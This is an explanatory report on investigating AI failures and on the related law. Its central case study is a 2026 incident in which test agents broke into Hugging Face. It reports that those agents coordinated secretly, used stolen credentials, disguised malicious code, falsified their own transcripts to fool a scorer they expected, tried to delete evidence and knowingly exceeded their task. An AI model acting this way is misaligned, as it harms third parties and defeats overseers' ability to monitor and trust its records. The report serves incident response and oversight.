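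Training data can do damage even when nobody has tampered with it. Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 examples with no harmful content, chosen by their gradients, raised a jailbreak success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same data. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Finding the responsible data therefore does not prove there was an attacker. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately.

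Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results of training-data tracing as indicators of a cause, not automatic proof, because in large models the methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Staeves and colleagues raise a similar concern about tools that explain a model's decisions. Nobody has yet evaluated these tools for forensic use, and because their uncertainty hasn't been measured, their findings would be hard to defend in court.

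### When the investigator doesn't have the model

Some investigators have neither the model's files nor the provider's cooperation. AI Psychiatry, a tool from 2024, recovers a model from a copy of a computer's memory so that an investigator can run it again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this approach "reanimation". It could help investigate a drone or car that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because the manufacturer's copy would not match the model that failed. Customers of a hosted model can't use this approach, because it requires access to the machine while the model is still in memory.

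A regulator who can see only a model's inputs and outputs can train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original, and then study the surrogate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a surrogate can't show whether the fault lay in the original model or in its input, and that the field has no agreed way to state how uncertain such findings are.

### Finding the decisive error among several agents

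When several agents share a task, the agent that causes the harm may have acted on another's mistake. Suppose a research agent misreads a conference date at step 4, a planning agent copies the date into an itinerary at step 7, and a booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong day at step 12. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed, which here is the misread date.

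The paper that introduced Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed runs by groups of agents, proposed three ways for a language model to find this error. The model can read the whole log at once, examine each step in turn, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the error. Halving takes only six choices to narrow 64 steps down to one, but every choice has to be right. If the model chooses correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 53% chance of reaching the right step.

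An investigator can test a suspected cause by correcting that step and rerunning the rest of the task. If the booking agent then buys the right ticket in most runs, the misread date was probably decisive. Correcting step 7 would also produce the right ticket, so the investigator has to test the earlier steps before settling on a cause.

The step that caused a failure may not be the most useful one to repair. The research agent may misread dates only occasionally, while the booking agent never checks a date with the user before it spends money. Adding that check would also catch date errors that start elsewhere.

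### Responding without destroying the evidence

The quickest ways to stop an attack can erase the evidence. Restarting OpenClaw, for example, deletes its older runtime logs. An operator who discovers an attack should first cut off the agent's access to accounts and networks, then copy its memory and logs before restarting it.

In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for response playbooks and recovery plans. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer three short playbooks, based on what the investigator can reach:

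- With the model and its training data, collect the short-lived records first, then save and sign the weights and datasets before analyzing them.
- With the deployment records, freeze copies of the document store, logs and settings, then replay the incident on the parts within reach.
- With only inputs and outputs, save timestamped transcripts and ask the provider for evidence early, before it updates the model.

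In all three cases, the report should state how confident the investigator is in each finding and what they could not examine. The playbooks mostly cover evidence and give little guidance on repair. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call them a first scaffold, and nobody has yet evaluated them on a collection of real investigations.

### When a repair is enough

The right repair depends on where the fault is stored:

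| Cause | Repair | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted document | Delete or correct it | The agent has copied the false content into its notes |
| Prompt injection | Remove the text and limit what the agent can do without approval | Another outsider can plant new text, and the limits don't cover the action it asks for |
| Substituted or updated model | Roll back to a version whose fingerprint matches the approved one | The older version has the same weakness |
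| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Remove the data and repeat the fine-tuning from a clean model | Tracing missed some of the data, or the starting model was also poisoned |
| Software fault | Correct the software and replay the recorded model outputs through it | The fault also exists in another route to the same action |
| No attack | Retrain the model, filter its outputs or restrict its use | The failure appears in uses that the repair doesn't cover |

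Agents make deletion harder because they can save what they read. OpenClaw adds its long-term memory file to the model's standing instructions and tells the agent to read the two most recent daily notes at the start of each session. If the agent copied a planted instruction into one of those files, the instruction would remain after the original document was deleted. The attacker may also have used the agent to create a scheduled job or change its settings. A thorough repair therefore covers the notes, jobs, settings and any passwords the agent could read, as well as the document.

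Rollback is quick, but it works only if the operator knows when the fault entered the system. If poisoned data arrived in March and the operator restores a model from April, the backdoor remains. Staeves and colleagues point to old test results, user feedback and version histories as ordinary records that can show when the abnormal behaviour first appeared.

Deleting poisoned files from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The operator has to retrain the model or use an unlearning method. Retraining a fine-tuned model means starting again from the model as it was before fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than building a new one. Shan and colleagues note that poisoning attacks need a critical mass of examples, so the repair can work even if tracing misses some. At a recall of 96.8%, tracing would miss 32 of 1,000 poisoned examples. Whether 32 are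 enough for the attack to succeed depends on the attack, so the operator has to test the retrained model.

Retraining can help even when no attacker has tampered with the training data. Reddy and colleagues scored the examples in a public training set by how closely they were linked to unsafe responses, removed the top fifth (about 188,000 examples), and trained several models on the rest. The success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, fell by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their abilities. The attack still worked in many cases, so the operator would need other safeguards too.

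The operator also has to close the route by which the poisoned data arrived, or the next round of training could bring it back. Shan and colleagues give the examples of dropping an unreliable data supplier and securing a server that an intruder had broken into.

Investigators need to test a repair by replaying the recorded incident. If the failure occurred in 30% of replays before the repair and in none of 300 replays after it, the rule of three puts the new failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That result applies only to the recorded incident, so the operator also needs to test the repair with adaptive attacks.

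## What have investigations of real failures shown?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had detailed records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but it didn't connect those records with the break-in until after Hugging Face announced it. Investigators of other failures have also found records that nobody understood in time, or that weren't available to the people who needed them.

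### The warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI described several earlier signs of trouble:

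| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
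| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a server that agents had overloaded | Responders found that the server was compromised, and OpenAI took it offline. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual credential activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
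| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Staff had seen agents on the internet more than six weeks before it began, and responders had traced suspicious activity to the right test two weeks before. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have acted on that information, didn't know about it in early July.

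Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Scanning a network may have looked normal for agents in a hacking test.

Researchers later searched about 1,300 agent transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which it tried to.

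### How the two companies made the connection

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files from an account with a third company, where the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been storing material. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in those files while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

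OpenAI's monitoring tool did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and finding the connection might have depended on Hugging Face following up the server name.

### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

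The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and on the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI had intended all the agents to work in isolation, but METR concluded from these sources that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

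OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

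OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair best estimate, but one miss in 100 is also consistent with a true figure of about 95%.

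The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the coverage. The investigators discovered only with the larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

Even in the final set, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's virtual computer had been reset to an earlier state. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages it had posted but did not remember sending. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent checked a clock. When they tested this method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off.

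The outside investigators also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the compromised server and its message board with an empty one. OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, and its own report dates events there back to April.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, and rated the examples they found. Other agents then studied and summarised the highest-rated examples and a random selection. People checked what they could, but the summaries alone came to more than a thousand pages. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which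 OpenAI provided free.

METR found these AI analysts unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. One analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

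The AI analysts' errors affect some findings more than others. Programs counted the messages using fixed rules, so a sympathetic analyst could not have changed that total much. The figure of 700 participants depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol judged what counts as taking part. The least reliable finding is that agents rarely tried to hide their actions from people, because an analyst that overlooks deception would produce the same result. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but METR did not examine how they reached it.

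The choice of analyst also created a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but METR could not rule them out. They could have measured the problem by adding transcripts with known deceptions and counting how many the AI analysts missed, much as benchmark organisers test their automated judges. METR describes individual errors but does not report a miss rate.

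Despite these faults, METR thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. Using a different developer's model as a second analyst would at least have removed the worry that the AI analyst was covering for copies of itself.

### Records that the agents could change

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created on purpose. The agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the result "SPOOFTEST".

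The agents made false entries because, after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the steps an agent took to prepare them remained visible. However, their search missed at least one known case, and better falsification would have been harder to notice.

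OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR reports altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's statement is wrong if its monitors read those transcripts, though both accounts could be right if the monitors read a different record. Neither organisation explains the difference.

The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. The investigators found agents that had tried to delete messages, but none that had succeeded. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check what happened that day.

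These are real examples of a problem that earlier research had mostly studied using invented ones. Signing the transcripts, like using a hash chain, would have protected the false entries along with the true ones.

### Where the accounts differ

METR published its findings without having seen OpenAI's report. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details. METR says that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI says it found 14. The two organisations may have counted different things, such as credentials the agent tested and credentials it posted.

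A more important disagreement is about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would help prevent copying but would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

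In the transcripts, METR also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and went ahead. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. This corrected an early impression of the incident. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could observe what the agents did to its systems, but OpenAI held the record of their reasoning.

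These passages may not fully explain the agents' behaviour, but they are good evidence that the rules were in the text the agents were working from.

Neither report explains why the attack slowed down. A large group of agents, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators, had stopped by early on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs but could not find out what. Hugging Face didn't cut off the remaining agents until the following day.

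### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported a shorter period, beginning on 7 July, when nearly all of the transcripts begin.

The agreement excluded both the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. The outside investigators therefore could not assess why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, or whether the company had responded properly to any of the other warnings.

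OpenAI covers some of the excluded events in its own report and says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It explained the dates to METR by saying that a model first gained administrator access to the server on 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. When the investigators asked for more complete records in early August, OpenAI replied that collecting them would take much more time. It later provided most of what they had asked for and invited them back twice.

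OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They say they stand by their conclusions.

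Before the report came out, The Decoder wrote that METR thought a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's repairs would deal with the cause. METR expected this to take weeks or months and to require deep access. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and neither question was within their scope.

### The search for a cause

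OpenAI looked for the cause in its own training records and found that the research model had sometimes received rewards for getting round the limits of a task. In one training run, the model probed its surroundings more often as training went on. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

OpenAI also blames impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. From these figures, one can calculate how much more likely an unsolved task was to come up than a solved one:

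(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one, but this does not prove that impossibility was the cause. Agents presumably work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, so longer reasoning could also explain the association. Repeating the test with the same limits on reasoning but without the impossible tasks would help separate the two explanations.

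The outside investigators could not run such a test because they had no access to the research model. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, and it preserved the model as evidence, but the investigators could not replay any part of the incident and had to rely on records alone.

### Would the new monitoring have worked?

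OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The report makes this claim in one sentence and describes no test of it.

The claim is plausible. Agents began writing to the new message board on the afternoon of 8 July, and the first Hugging Face data reached them early on 11 July, about two and a half days later. The monitor could have taken about a day and a half to notice the agents' activity, and the claim would still hold. METR's transcripts also contain many passages in which agents openly discuss cheating and breaking into systems.

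There are three reasons for caution. First, OpenAI says hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor designed after an incident should detect that incident, but the next failure may look different.

OpenAI also doesn't report the monitor's false alarm rate. Its July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, it would produce 200 false alarms, and staff might start dismissing alerts. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If there were many false alarms, teams would have to either keep pausing their work or judge alerts hastily.

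Finally, an alert does not stop an attack. On 27 June a tool raised the alarm and responders found the source, but the test continued. The new 30-minute rule addresses this failure more directly than better detection would, if staff follow it during important tests.

Outside researchers could test the claim by running the monitor, unchanged, on the July transcripts mixed with many ordinary ones. They would record when the first real alert came and how many false alerts came before it. They should also include incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied. METR could not do this because checking OpenAI's report was outside its scope.

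OpenAI describes some testing of a different safeguard, in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or the false-alarm rate, but this is better evidence than it offers for the monitor.

### Other failures

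Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to disclose break-ins by its models. On 30 July 2026, it announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of which dated back to April, at least three months earlier.

In 2018, an Uber car that was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel, struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash without Uber setting the limits, and considered the responsibility of both the company and the driver. Its public file on the crash contains 44 items. Staeves and colleagues used the crash to test their FALC catalogue.

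Of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence in that file, 20 were policies and procedures, including rules on mobile phones, limits on driving time and the training of safety drivers. The remaining 10 included sensor data and the car's changing classifications of the pedestrian. The investigators could therefore examine how the company worked as well as what its software did. At OpenAI, METR had far richer records of the AI system's behaviour, but its scope did not include how the company handled the warnings.

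In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disputed access to the crash data. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the moments before the crash. Their expert recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, most of it punitive.

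The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because they could examine the copy of the data held in the car without the company's help. In July 2026, Hugging Face's records similarly allowed OpenAI to confirm what its own files suggested. But nobody outside OpenAI had a second copy of the agents' transcripts, so METR could test whether the collection was nearly complete only by comparing it with a message board that OpenAI had also supplied.

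## What do laws and standards require, and how could courts use the results?

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, starting in December 2027. An EU directive that applies from December 2026 requires courts to presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence. US state laws focus on incident reports from the largest developers. None of these laws sets a required score on an attack benchmark.

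### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's duties on logging and testing apply to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work.

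These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer, because if a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A single sale is enough to qualify, so a company that sells one copy of a recruiting agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

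Several kinds of system discussed so far fall outside these duties. EU aviation and vehicle law covers drones and cars, so the AI Act's articles on logging, testing and incident reports don't apply to them directly. Regulators have to write similar requirements into those laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same category, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. An assistant that gives investment advice is probably not high-risk, because the financial uses listed in Annex III are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex III does clearly cover recruiting agents.

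### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

The article specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other features. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

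The provider of a recruiting agent has to work out which events serve the three purposes. It might record each applicant's score and the time but not the text the model received. If an applicant hid an instruction in a CV, investigators would have no record of it. A regulator could argue that such a log fails to reveal risks, but Article 12 doesn't mention the model's context, its version or its tool calls. It also doesn't require hashes, signatures or any other protection against tampering.

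*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions would not be enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Such a log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not whether she had seen the CV or had the authority to overrule the agent. This is one reading of a rule that has not yet taken effect, and it would require considerably more than Article 12's wording does.

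Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits the duty to logs under the company's control, so an employer whose recruiting agent stores everything on the provider's servers may have almost nothing to keep unless its contract gives it a copy.

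### What the EU requires on attacks

Article 15 requires providers to give high-risk systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, including poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. These measures are close to the alerts, playbooks and recovery plans that Siva Kumar and colleagues called for in 2018.

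The article also requires the Commission to work with measurement organisations to encourage the development of benchmarks. It doesn't specify a benchmark or a numerical threshold for "appropriate". Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system. A buyer will receive the provider's own claim, which may be based on a static test that an adaptive attacker could easily beat.

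Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties apply to the model itself, whatever product it is used in.

The Omnibus adds a rule that depends even more directly on resistance to jailbreaks. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will ban certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical modification, if its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

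According to the introductory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The assessment must account for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. To apply this test, a regulator needs to know which safeguards competitors use and how well those safeguards withstand attack. A benchmark could provide good evidence of both. This may be the first place where an EU authority has to weigh benchmark results. The introductory text guides interpretation of the law but doesn't itself create duties.

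### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these time limits:

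| Incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link sooner, and it can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

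Each period starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report months later than a careful one without missing a deadline. The meaning of "aware" would also matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where some OpenAI staff knew about warning signs but its leaders did not. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance by August 2025 and released a draft that September. The draft covers awareness and how to assess causation, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

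That page dates the reporting duty to December 2027 and August 2028, whereas artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. The wording of the law supports the earlier date, because the Omnibus postponed only part of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed part includes the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover, so the later dates are more realistic.

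Article 73 also protects evidence. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the cause, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. Because the rule covers investigations, it is less clear whether it would stop a provider from restarting an agent to end an attack if the restart deletes runtime logs. The rule also doesn't expressly bind a deployer that reports through the provider.

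Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard way for providers to disclose evidence to outside investigators. The Omnibus partly fills this gap for systems that the AI Office supervises. These include many systems made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and fine a company that gives misleading answers. If a company refuses to comply, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers don't cover an independent firm that builds its product on another company's model, because national authorities supervise that firm.

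### Evidence in product-liability cases

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that courts had generally not held software vendors liable for attacks under product-liability law. They expected an EU framework on liability for machine learning by mid-2019.

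An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability for a defective product by pointing out that an attacker contributed to the harm.

The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The bystander hit by a drone could therefore claim under it, but a client whose financial assistant sent $5,000 to a fraudster could not, and neither could a job applicant whom a recruiting agent unfairly rejected. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

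A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the claimant shows that:

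- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty even after disclosure and shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a manufacturer starts selling drones in 2027, and one falls on a bystander during an ordinary flight. The drone recorded its camera images, the vision model's outputs, the model's hash and every command from the pilot. These records show that the vision model worked correctly and that the pilot switched off the motors in mid-air, so the manufacturer can use them to rebut a presumption that the drone malfunctioned. If the records had shown that the model misread an altered image, they would have helped the bystander. The manufacturer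 would then have had a reason to hide them, but hiding them would have led the court to presume a defect.

Firm B's drone recorded nothing. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so Firm B may not have breached it. But a drone that falls from the sky in ordinary use has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, which raises a separate presumption. Firm B may have no evidence to rebut it.

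The directive is therefore stricter with a company that hides its records than with one that never kept any. Firm B is worse off than a company whose records clear it, but may be better off than one whose records reveal a serious defect. Where the AI Act requires logging, a claimant could also argue that a company without logs broke a mandatory safety rule. For that argument to succeed, the court would have to accept that the logging rule was meant to prevent the injury in question.

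The deadlines for suing also run well past the period for which companies must keep logs. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but usually no more than ten years after the product went on sale. By the time a claim arrives, a company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum may have destroyed the evidence that would have cleared it.

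The directive applies through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts would have to interpret existing national law as consistently with the directive as that law's wording allows, but the new presumptions might still be unavailable.

### State laws in the United States

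California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

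The law defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would count only under the fourth category.

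SB 53 requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework and to describe how much they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require an independent audit, set a minimum test result, or require anyone to keep logs of a deployed system's actions. Its main rule on records is that a developer that removes sensitive passages from its published documents must keep the full versions for five years.

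New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Faster reports may help authorities contain an incident, but investigators will still depend on the records the developer chose to keep. Most companies that build products on these models are too small for either law to cover, so neither would help in a suit against the advice firm or the drone manufacturer.

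### Standards in progress

Technical standards could supply the detail that these laws leave out. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common logging capabilities for AI systems and a shared way of describing events, for use alongside a company's risk management. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers how to test generative AI systems that take text and produce text. With logs in one format and test reports that followed one procedure, investigators could compare systems from different companies much more easily.

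Both standards are voluntary. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. An international standard gains this status only if a European standards body adopts it and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to persuade the regulator that they meet the requirements.

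Standards bodies may agree on what a system should log sooner than they agree on how secure it must be. The log fields an investigator needs change slowly, while a list of attacks goes out of date as soon as attackers find new ones. A testing standard would probably last longer if it specified how to choose attacks, measure errors in judging whether they succeeded, and report the results, but left the list of attacks to benchmarks whose organisers can update them.

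### Could a benchmark define the standard of care?

Siva Kumar and colleagues hoped that benchmarks would inform the standard of care in negligence cases. No reported court decision appears to have relied on an adversarial benchmark, such as RobustBench, the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark or FAR.AI's leaderboard, to define reasonable care. None appears to have used FAR.AI's Minimal Standard either, which dates only from July 2026.

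The case for the Minimal Standard is that competitors already use the safeguards it relies on, so a court could find them feasible and affordable. A court can also require a precaution that most of an industry lacks. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors' systems are equally easy to jailbreak.

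Benchmark results can also show that a company knew about a weakness. A developer that received FAR.AI's advance report of dozens of universal jailbreaks and did nothing would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen harm somebody later caused with one of them. A court could accept this argument without accepting the benchmark's pass mark, so the argument is more likely to succeed than an attempt to turn the Minimal Standard into a legal rule.

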